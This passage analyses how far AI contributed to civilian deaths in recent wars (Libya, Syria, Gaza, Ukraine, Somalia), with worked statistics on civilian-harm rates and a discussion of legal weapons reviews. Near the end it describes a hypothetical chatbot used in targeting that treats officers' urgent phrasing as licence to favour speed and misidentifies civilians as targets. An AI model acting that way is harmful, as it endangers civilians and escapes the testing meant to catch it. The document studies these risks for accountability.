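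The panel attributed no deaths to the Kargu-2 either. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross case study, Rešlová reproduces a Verge article that said Haftar's forces had suffered "significant casualties" as a result of the drones. In the panel's paragraph, that phrase refers to the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

The head of STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the drone, insisted that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied the report. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. It adds that the allegations came from unnamed people. But the panel was writing about Libyan forces with Turkish advisers, so Turkish procedure is weak evidence of what a Libyan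 crew did. Kallenborn notes that Demir also acknowledged that Turkish platforms could use the technology. STM itself advertised machine learning for attacking vehicles and people.

Experts disagreed about how much to read into the report. According to UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, Kallenborn was among the first to write about the passage. He told The Verge that it "heavily implies" that machine learning was used. Jack McDonald, a lecturer at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's view is better supported. The panel had good grounds for saying that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, and it listed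 the transfer as a breach of the arms embargo. But it is unknown whether the drone ever chose a target there, and Kallenborn himself says that an autonomous Kargu-2 looks exactly like one under manual control.

### A car in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a labourer called Barakat home from an olive press. He remembers helicopters arriving and then being hit. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

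Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* revealed AI's role in 2026. Shabibi, drawing on the book, reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's image software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. For the seven years before the book, an investigator could have had the wreck, the survivor and the exact time of the strike without any reason to suspect that software was involved.

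If the account is right, AI contributed to the deaths, because a commander cannot attack a vehicle that nobody has noticed. They might well not have occurred without it, although a helicopter crew could have spotted the car a minute later. The software may still have made no mistake, since it detected a vehicle and there was one. Somebody then judged the vehicle to be a threat, on grounds that the public does not know. Software that works as designed can still contribute to civilian deaths if it draws attention to more things than people have time to check.

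### Lavender and Gospel

+972's account of Lavender came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. Their account is better evidence of what the AI contributed than any contract would be, because they described both what the software produced and what officers did with it. The magazine had earlier reported on Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike, whereas Lavender marks people.

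The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify members of armed groups or predict who belongs to them. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It had been more open about Gospel, which it described in November 2023 as using AI to produce targets quickly and recommend them to a human analyst.

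The reply confirms that Lavender exists and that analysts use it to look up suspected fighters. The remaining dispute is over whether the software itself rates people and how carefully anyone checks the results. Even if a manual describes a table of names as a database, officers may use it as a target list when they are busy. Human Rights Watch partly supports the officers' account, since it classes both systems as AI that draws inferences about people or objects. Only the military's own logs could show how carefully officers checked the results.

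Even if everything the officers said is true, they described a general practice, not particular strikes. A woman whose brother died when a bomb hit the flat downstairs cannot find out whether Lavender had marked the neighbour. The military had also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, so some of those killed would probably have died even if analysts had compiled the target list by hand.

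### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, refers to "at least one case" in which a drone with onboard AI "apparently selected a target without human oversight". He was writing in the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), published in November. He does not name the case there, but it is probably the attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, which killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

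The evidence comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone, a Russian Molniya, was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They carried a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin. It was not encrypted, so experts could examine its stored terrain images, which help the drone stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of target it should attack.

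This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from Libya. The missing antennas make a live operator unlikely, and the code makes it unlikely that the drones were just flying to fixed coordinates. Its weakness is that nearly all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed reporters two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Retellings also differ on which drones contained the computers. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions the wreckage of other drones, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that investigators also recovered modules from this attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but it cannot trace what resellers do with it.

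*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused "without a human in the loop". That phrase describes only the last part of the flight, because people had sent the drone to the gas station, where the software was supposed to pick an object such as a propane tank. If the station was not a military objective, the people who chose it broke the law before the software picked a target.

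AI's part in the deaths is hard to determine. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A pilot watching the video might have flown it over the roof, but it would then have reached a gas station with propane tanks, where it could have killed more people.

### Why some militaries are more exposed

These cases became public because someone with access to evidence was free to talk about it. Israeli officers spoke to Israeli journalists. American companies answer to staff and customers as well as to the Pentagon, and Google pulled out of Maven in 2018 after protests. STM belongs to the state whose conduct is in question. A Russian officer who described his army's targeting software to a reporter would risk prison. RUSI says that AI has become integral to Russian and Chinese targeting too, but public accounts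 of their software as detailed as those of Lavender are hard to find.

Captured equipment partly makes up for this in Russia's case. Russian drones come down in Ukraine, where experts take them apart and invite the press. Ukraine's former defence minister has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently, and no deaths from those tests have been reported. But any wreckage there ends up with Russia, and few independent reporters could go and check Russia's claims about it.

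As a result, the public knows most about Israel's target lists and Russia's drones. Russia may have such lists too, and Human Rights Watch counts two Israeli drone models among weapons that use AI in critical functions.

Like a count of confirmed incidents, a tally of attacks known to involve AI would make secretive forces look better. Suppose two forces each carry out 40 harmful attacks to which AI contributed, and outsiders discover its role in ten of one force's attacks and two of the other's. The more open force would look five times worse. Anyone publishing such a tally should list AI's role in the remaining attacks as unknown, not list those attacks as free of AI.

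### A scale of confidence

An investigator can use five levels to describe how much the evidence establishes about AI's role in a particular attack. Each level also requires meeting all those above it in the table.

| Level | What it means | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI was available | The force had a suitable system | Contracts, budgets, demonstrations |
| AI was in use | The force was using it in this campaign | Official statements, suppliers' records, wreckage from similar attacks |
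| AI was involved in this attack | It processed this target or ran on this weapon | Electronics from the weapon, a document about the strike |
| AI's output contributed | It changed what a person or the weapon did | A log, or a witness to both the output and the decision |
| AI's output was decisive | The harm would probably not have occurred without it | All of this, plus evidence of what people would otherwise have done |

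For Libya, the evidence supports only "available", because nobody has shown that a crew used the Kargu-2's autonomous mode. It supports "in use" for Minab and for most individual strikes in Gaza, even though the leaked accounts describe contribution as routine there. For Zaporizhzhia, it supports "contributed" if the drone that exploded was built like the ones investigators took apart. The case for "decisive" is strongest for Barisha, but it depends on one book's reporting.

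## Comparing rates of civilian harm

Even when outsiders cannot tell what software did in a particular attack, they can compare civilian harm over hundreds of attacks with the harm from another force's attacks, or from the same force's attacks before it had the software. To do that they need a rate, which is the harm divided by some total, called the denominator.

Comparisons of civilian harm rates can mislead in several ways. The two militaries may define the denominator differently, or observers may record a larger share of the harm one side causes. The forces may attack different kinds of target in different places. One side may also have loosened its rules of engagement, or changed something else that affects civilian harm, at the same time as it changed its technology.

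### What to divide by

This example compares two invented air forces over one month. Force A flies large raids. It makes 100 strikes, drops 400 bombs on 120 targets, and kills 300 combatants and 60 civilians. Force B mostly fires single missiles from drones. It makes 200 strikes, fires 250 missiles at 220 targets, and kills 150 combatants and 80 civilians.

| Civilians killed | Force A | Force B | Lower figure |
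|---|---|---|---|
| In total | 60 | 80 | A |
| Per 100 strikes | 60 | 40 | B |
| Per 100 munitions | 15 | 32 | A |
| Per 100 targets | 50 | 36 | B |
| Per 100 combatants killed | 20 | 53 | A |

A's spokesman would quote deaths per munition and B's would quote deaths per strike, and neither would be lying.

Rates of civilian harm are usually calculated per strike, because militaries announce strikes and neighbours hear them. But not all armed forces count strikes the same way. The US-led coalition against Islamic State used "strike" for one or more attacks in roughly the same place, so four bombs on one compound could be a single strike. A force that counted each bomb separately could report a rate four times lower for the same conduct. Even accounts of the same campaign can use different units. The Pentagon's AI chief spoke of 13,000 targets in Iran, while *America’s AI War Has No Civilian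 Stop Rule* (2026) refers to 13,500 strikes.

Munitions are easier to define, but outsiders rarely know how many a force used, and a commander can lower the rate of harm per munition by dropping extra bombs on an empty runway. Counting harm per target suits software that nominates targets, since each target is a recommendation that somebody acted on. But the force doing the bombing decides whether a farm with five buildings counts as one target or five.

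Dividing civilian deaths by combatants killed sets civilian harm against something like military gain, but the attacker usually decides who was a combatant. If an attack kills 60 combatants and 40 civilians, it kills 67 civilians for every 100 combatants. If the attacker labels 20 of those civilians as fighters, the figure falls to 25, because the mistake lowers the civilian count and raises the combatant count. In The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Donald Bolduc, who headed US special operations in Africa, described a practice that would have this effect. He said that all men of military age counted as legitimate targets if they were with suspected members of the Somali armed group al-Shabaab in places the US considered supportive of it. The measure also makes no sense for attacks on bridges and depots, which may kill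 no combatants.

The best denominator is probably the number of targets attacked for a claim about software that nominates targets, and the number of weapons launched for a claim about a self-guiding weapon. Whoever makes the claim should choose the denominator before seeing the results.

### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

An American study of drones shows how the choice of rate can change a comparison. Larry Lewis, an analyst advising the US military, used classified records of air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. A drone attack was about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than an attack by a crewed aircraft, according to the announcement in Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*. But Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes his finding that the number of casualties per incident was nearly the same for both. An investigator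 who looked only at attacks that hurt civilians would therefore have seen almost no difference between drones and crewed aircraft.

Some retellings confused the rate of civilian harm per attack with the total number of casualties. The Guardian, quoted in Geographical Imaginations (2013), said that drones "caused 10 times more civilian casualties". If drones made 100 attacks and crewed aircraft made 1,000, and ten attacks of each kind hurt civilians, a drone attack would be ten times as likely to hurt civilians, but drones would have caused about the same number of casualties as crewed aircraft.

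The finding surprised people because drones had a reputation for precision, but it does not show that the drone was to blame. Just Security reports that Lewis's institute, CNA, used the finding in a later paper to argue that a platform's characteristics do not explain the harm on their own. Crews may have differed in training, or commanders may have given drones the harder jobs, such as picking out one man in a village. Only the executive summary of the study is public, so outsiders cannot compare drones and crewed aircraft on the same kind of mission. The finding is a good reason to distrust claims that a precise technology must be humane, but it can't be used to predict how any other technology will perform.

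### Similar targets in similar places

A force can have a lower rate of civilian harm than another everywhere it fights and still have a higher overall rate. In the next example, also invented, forces C and D each make 1,000 strikes.

| Strikes that harmed civilians | Force C | Force D |
|---|---|---|
| In cities | 160 of 800 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| In the countryside | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
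| Overall | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |

C is more careful in both settings, but it looks more than twice as bad because it fights mostly in cities. Statisticians correct for this by applying each force's rates to the same mix of strikes. If half of each force's strikes were in cities, C would harm civilians in 11 percent of its strikes and D in 14 percent. The same method works for daylight, type of target or size of warhead, as long as each group contains enough strikes to give a meaningful rate.

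This correction can also hide the effect of AI. If C bombs cities so often because its software is good at finding militants' apartments and poor at finding trucks under trees, the shift towards cities is part of the AI's effect. Comparing city strikes only with other city strikes leaves that out. The corrected rate is the right one for judging how carefully C attacks a given kind of target, but the raw rate better reflects what happened to civilians after C bought the software.

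### Harm that nobody records

Every recorded rate also depends on the detection rate, the share of harmful strikes that observers record. Suppose reporters can travel where one force fights but not where another does. The first force harms civilians in 10 percent of its strikes, and observers record 90 percent of those cases. The second harms civilians in 20 percent of its strikes, and observers record 30 percent of those cases. The published rates would be 9 percent and 6 percent, so the second force would appear safer even though its strikes harm civilians twice as often.

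How unequal does detection have to be to cause this? The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate. Call the true rates p₁ and p₂ and the detection rates d₁ and d₂, with the first force truly safer, so p₁ is smaller than p₂. The ranking reverses when p₁ × d₁ is greater than p₂ × d₂, which is the same as

d₁ / d₂ > p₂ / p₁.

The second force is twice as harmful, but it appears less harmful than the first if observers are more than twice as likely to detect the first force's harmful strikes as the second's. In the example, they are three times as likely.

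Readers of published figures don't know the true rates, but they can apply the same rule in reverse. When one force's recorded rate is 1.5 times the other's, the ranking is wrong if observers are more than 1.5 times as likely to detect the first force's harmful strikes. Since no detection rate can exceed 100 percent, observers would have to miss more than a third of the second force's harmful strikes, which is plausible in a war. A ranking based on a tenfold gap is much less likely to be wrong, because observers would have to miss more than nine in ten.

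Militaries' own records can badly undercount strikes that kill civilians. Between April 2016 and June 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq (Common Dreams, 2017). In *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, 31 times the rate in the coalition's own data. That data listed 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017).

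The survey is valuable because it started from air strikes rather than from reports of civilian deaths. Khan told PBS that they tried to establish how many air strikes had hit three areas, downtown Qaiyara, Shura and the Aden district of East Mosul, and how many of them had harmed civilians. They found that 20 of 103 strikes had, and about half of those 20 had no discernible target nearby. They then gave the coalition the coordinates of each site, to separate its strikes from those of the Iraqi air force. An American captain had assured them that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed, but *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018), an extract from their article, says this was not always true.

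With only 103 strikes, the true share for places like these could be from about 13 to 28 percent. Three built-up areas also cannot represent a campaign that included strikes on vehicles in open desert. But even 13 percent is 20 times the official figure, and the choice of places alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

If a military fails to recognise that a strike harmed civilians, the strike still counts towards its total, but as a harmless one. In September 2015 the coalition mistook a family home in Mosul for an Islamic State headquarters and killed four people. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) reports that officials later admitted the error. Until they did, the strike would have lowered the coalition's recorded rate of civilian harm.

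Observers miss harmless strikes too, and this can make a secretive force look worse. Suppose two forces each make 200 strikes, 20 of which harm civilians. Local people report 80 percent of the harmful strikes and 30 percent of the harmless ones, because a strike on an empty field attracts little attention. The first force announces all of its strikes, so observers record 16 harmful strikes out of 200, or 8 percent. The second announces none, so observers learn of only 16 harmful strikes and 54 harmless ones. Its recorded rate is 16 out of 70, or 23 percent, even though both forces acted identically.

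*Appendix A* (2023), a table compiled from Airwars' data and published by UCLA's law school, counts 329 likely US air strikes in Somalia against al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda. The US military's Africa Command had claimed 245 of them. Anyone calculating a rate of civilian harm has to decide how to treat the other 84.

Detection rates are hard to measure, though two independent lists can help. Suppose one group records 40 harmful attacks, another records 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first group caught 20 of the second group's 30, so its detection rate is probably around two thirds, and the real total around 60. This estimate will be too low if the groups copy each other or miss the same remote villages, and in practice they often do both.

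### Maven in Somalia

Shabibi's study of Somalia, published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to measure what military AI did to civilians. According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after its arrival. In the table below, the deaths per strike and the final column are calculated from the other figures, which come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the full article.

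| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4-fold |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2-fold |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3-fold |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4-fold |

The headline of The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) is true, but most of the rise came from the number of strikes. Deaths rose 3.2-fold because strikes rose 2.4-fold, from 64 to 153, and deaths per strike rose 1.3-fold. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. If only the deadliness of strikes had changed, there would have been about eight additional deaths. The remaining 11 occurred because the added strikes were also deadlier.

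Deaths per strike is also an unreliable measure here, because it depends heavily on a few strikes that killed many people. One more strike in the earlier period that killed eight people would have made the two rates almost equal.

The share of strikes that harmed civilians is steadier. It rose from roughly 14 percent (one in seven, or about nine of 64 strikes) to 20 percent (one in five, or about 31 of 153). If the risk had stayed at the four-year average of about 18 percent, a gap of six points or more between the two periods would still occur by chance about three times in ten. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in 20 before they treat a difference as real. Because the reported figure is "more than 1 in 5", the second count could be above 31, but Airwars would have needed to find about 41 harmful strikes, over a quarter of the period's total, to pass that test.

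The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17. A study would need some 600 strikes in each period to reliably detect a true rise from 14 to 20 percent. So Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, but the sample is too small to show either that it didn't or that it made individual strikes more dangerous.

A bigger problem than chance is that American policy changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not hurt or kill civilians. Bolduc told The Intercept that the standard of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically", and that the command then made strikes it would not have made before. Looser rules alone could account for more strikes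 and for a larger share of them harming civilians.

The timing also suggests that Maven does not explain most of the increase in strikes. Amnesty International's yearly totals, quoted by the Mail & Guardian, were 14 air strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The steepest growth came in 2017, when Maven was present for at most a few weeks. The pressure to strike more had begun even earlier. The War Horse, which gives Airwars' higher count of 19 strikes for 2016, reports that the Obama administration had already widened its authority that year to allow strikes in defence of American and African troops.

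Anyone could use Airwars' incident records to check whether the share of strikes that harmed civilians jumped between March and December 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven had not arrived. If it jumped in those months and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. But there were only about 35 strikes in all of 2017, of which perhaps five would have harmed civilians, so two more or fewer harmful strikes would change the answer. A comparison with another American campaign that had the same loosening but no Maven would be better, though outsiders don't know where the software was in use.

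According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Shabibi's article acknowledges the looser rules, the transfer of authority to approve strikes further down the chain of command, and a growing use of private contractors. It also says that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. This secrecy also makes any effect of AI harder to detect, because the strikes that used it can't be separated from those that didn't. If only a quarter of the later strikes used Maven, and it doubled the risk in those, the overall share would rise only from 14 to 17.5 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 153 strikes.

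Detection may have changed too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the material on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, and Airwars later took it over. Airwars' 2020 review estimated 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007, compared with the Bureau's estimate of 10 to 58. Part of the increase came from including ground raids and newly released documents. By the rule above, a recorded rise from 14 to 20 percent could occur without any real change if recorders caught 60 percent of harmful strikes in the earlier period and 86 percent in the later one. No direct evidence shows that this happened, and Airwars also re-examined the earlier years.

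The choice of incidents also matters. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' Somalia page gives a minimum of 91 for all the years since 2007 when counting only incidents graded "confirmed" or "fair". The study therefore probably includes some weaker or contested cases. That is defensible, since many deaths have only one source because of al-Shabaab's restrictions, but a version limited to the better-documented cases would be useful.

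There are still reasons to suspect the software. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes the article as saying that the first Maven models had "a detection accuracy below 30 percent" in new terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, where the models' first training footage came from. Maven was also meant to find more targets faster, which is consistent with the rise in strikes. If it made some of the additional strikes possible, it contributed to deaths even if each strike was as careful as before. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the Somalia data do not support that claim either.

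The war in Iran offers far more strikes, but Maven supported almost all of them, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, so there are hardly any strikes without it to compare. The Pentagon could help by saying which strikes used AI. Central Command has addressed this for at least one, a mistaken strike in Iraq in February 2024, when a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". That answer does not show whether the command could sort all of its strikes this way.

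### What the United States and Britain report

Official casualty figures should make these comparisons easier. Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on the civilians its operations kill, and Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) calls the United States one of the only countries whose military does so publicly. According to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn, 2026), the Pentagon's report on 2025 acknowledged 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, along with nine earlier deaths. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's claim in that report of "a strong record of compliance with the law of war".

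All 153 deaths the Pentagon acknowledged came from three incidents during a seven-week bombing campaign in Yemen. One strike killed 80 people at a port, another killed 68 at a detention centre for migrants, and a third killed five in the capital. For the same campaign, Airwars found at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents. The Pentagon therefore acknowledged about 68 percent of the deaths Airwars counted but only 10 percent of the incidents. This makes its figures a bit low for comparing deaths per strike and nearly useless for comparing the share of strikes that harmed civilians. Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military, which suggests that the official count would be even lower in a war that no outside group was recording. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that another 15 attacks were still under review.

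A military's count of civilian deaths depends as much on whom it defines as a civilian as on how carefully it investigates. US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon's count includes none of them. Turse writes that the administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists" and has given no evidence for this. Counting them as civilians would raise the year's total by nearly 80 percent.

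US forces made more than 1,000 strikes in Yemen, so civilians died in about 3 percent of them, compared with harm in about 20 percent of the Somalia strikes after Maven arrived. This difference doesn't show that American forces had become seven times more careful, because many of the Yemen strikes hit radars, launchers and storage sites, while those in Somalia mostly targeted people. The two totals may also be based on different ways of counting strikes, and people recording harm have less time for each incident during a week of heavy bombing than after a single drone strike.

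The official record of civilian deaths in Somalia has always been thin. Africa Command said in 2019 that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. On the same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. Within weeks the command admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed two, and its total for the whole campaign has since reached five. In 2018 the command tracked 14 allegations and judged two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The command interviewed no civilian witnesses in the 37 cases from Somalia and Libya that researchers from Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict reviewed. It said it lacked access to areas held by al-Shabaab and had other ways of assessing claims.

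Since 2025 the command has released even less. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that it still announces strikes but no longer gives estimates of casualties or assessments of civilian harm. Anyone repeating Shabibi's study for 2026 would have an official count of strikes to use as the denominator, excluding any covert ones, but would depend on local people for all information about harm. Al-Shabaab restricts the internet where it rules, and The Intercept (2023) found that it forces the phone company to suspend service. The Somali government arrests journalists who report critically on its security forces, according to *US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed*.

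Britain publishes much less than the United States about the people its attacks kill. For years it acknowledged only one civilian death from its bombing of Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, while claiming to have killed or injured several thousand fighters. So low a civilian toll would be extraordinary, given what Khan and Gopal found on the ground about the same coalition's strikes. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton 2026) criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting. Without a record from before the change, Britain will not be able to show that the new systems made civilians safer, even if they did.

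The coalition as a whole admitted to 1,437 casualties, while Airwars counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths. Many of the admissions began as referrals from Airwars, so the lists are not independent, and nobody can use their overlap to estimate how many deaths both missed.

### Russia, Israel and Ukraine

None of these three states publishes an annual report like the American one, so outsiders have to calculate rates of civilian harm from other sources, whose gaps differ by country.

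The civilian harm Russia causes is fairly well documented in government-held Ukraine, where UN monitors verify civilian deaths and sort them by type of weapon. Ukraine's air force also publishes the number of drones and missiles Russia launches each night. Dividing deaths by launches gives a rate that is closer to usable than anything available for most wars. But the launch figures come from Russia's enemy, and the rate depends heavily on Ukrainian air defences. If Ukraine shoots down 80 percent of the drones one month and 90 percent the next, deaths per launch may halve without Russia taking any more care. Dividing by the number of drones that got through would be fairer, though debris from those shot down also kills people.

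Russian officials report civilian deaths from Ukraine's attacks on Russia and on occupied territory, but UN monitors have had no access to check these reports. Russia's defence ministry announces how many drones it says it shot down, but not how many got through. A rate calculated from those figures would leave out the drones most likely to have hurt someone.

Israel has at times announced totals of targets struck and fighters killed in Gaza. The health ministry's lists of the dead do not separate fighters from civilians, so estimates of civilian deaths per fighter killed vary enormously depending on whose count of dead fighters one accepts. Dividing all deaths by targets struck avoids that dispute, but it counts the deaths of lawful targets as harm and makes a force that attacks fighters in the open look worse.

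Some groups cover all of these wars using one method. Action on Armed Violence, Overton's organisation, counts casualties from explosive weapons worldwide using English-language news reports. It includes only incidents that hurt somebody, so its data can't show what share of strikes cause harm. ACLED, which logs political violence around the world, also records strikes that killed nobody, but it often merges several attacks in one place on one day into a single event, and it misses unreported attacks. Data like these can be used to compare how many civilians each state's harmful attacks kill on average. On that measure, drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan looked the same.

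## What weapons reviews and outside tests can show

Most of the evidence described so far comes from past attacks. Governments also defend their AI by citing steps they took before any attack, especially weapons reviews, in which a state's own lawyers assess whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Outsiders can seldom read these reviews, but they can test public AI models, some of which are closely related to the models that militaries use.

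### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state first studies a weapon and again when it buys or adopts it, and a buyer cannot rely on the seller's review. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews, according to a 2019 article cited in Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). Buchan thinks many parties probably neglect the duty.

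The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires legal reviews of new weapons, but both review weapons as a matter of policy. Some lawyers also derive a duty to review from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires every state to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that a state that fields military AI without checking whether it can use the system lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. They think this duty suits AI better than Article 36 does, because it isn't limited to weapons, means and methods of warfare and continues after a system enters service. Buchan accepts the duty but thinks it obliges states to check a weapon only before fielding it, and only against humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 also covers other law, such as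 human rights law.

States can decide who conducts their weapons reviews. Some have a standing committee, while others may leave the review to a single official or to a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review complicated AI, because the reviewer needs engineers to explain the training and test results.

Reviewers first ask whether any rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, they turn to general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They may approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve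 it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. Reviewers cannot settle proportionality in advance, because it depends on the particular attack.

### What is different about AI

A system's performance can depend heavily on the setting, and testers cannot try every setting. Neural networks are also opaque, so Buchan warns that good test results may reflect luck more than judgement. An enemy can deceive the software too, for instance by changing how a school bus looks so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

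Kwik describes a hypothetical failure that ordinary testing could easily miss. Officers under pressure phrase their requests urgently when they use a chatbot to help analyse targets. The model, which had performed well in earlier tests and deployments, treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy and misidentifies civilians as targets. Kwik adds that even a simulated emergency might not have exposed the fault, because testers who know they are in a simulation may write differently from frightened officers.

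Reviewers have traditionally assessed a weapon once, before it enters service, but suppliers keep updating and retraining AI. Buchan thinks a new review is needed only after a material change, such as turning software that guards a state's own networks into software that attacks the enemy's. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. British policy is to review a system again after any change in its use or capability. Even if every state followed its own rule, Britain would review a targeting system again if a new language model changed what the system could do, while another state might call the same replacement routine maintenance.

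Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support systems need a review. Buchan argues that software is a "means" of warfare if it collects and processes information used in targeting. By that test, if Article 36 applied to Israel, it had to review Lavender and Gospel even though people made the final decisions. Navigation software would not qualify. The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems. That would probably include a system like Israel's Iron Dome, which detects a rocket, predicts where it will land and launches an interceptor in one continuous process. Maven's part in an attack ends when it displays a recommendation, so US policy may not require the Pentagon to review it.

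Much of the information that reviewers need belongs to suppliers, who may withhold it as a trade secret. Bruun and Goussac, writing for the Red Cross's blog, found few references to humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Anduril, Anthropic and BAE Systems. A recruitment page is weak evidence of what a company's lawyers know, but they are right that a state needs its own means of checking a supplier's claims, because the legal duty remains with the state.

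### What states have made public

States usually keep their weapons reviews secret, but some publish their procedures. Australia released a guide to its reviews in 2024. Britain, which is bound by Article 36, has published a short account of its practice, including its policy of reviewing foreign equipment that another country's forces already use.

What a promise covers can also depend on definitions. Britain's defence ministry used to define autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), so it could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The American definition is much broader and includes missile defences that have existed for decades. If both countries had promised to examine every autonomous weapon closely, the American promise would have covered far more weapons.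 Britain softened its definition in 2022, but it is still narrower than the American one.

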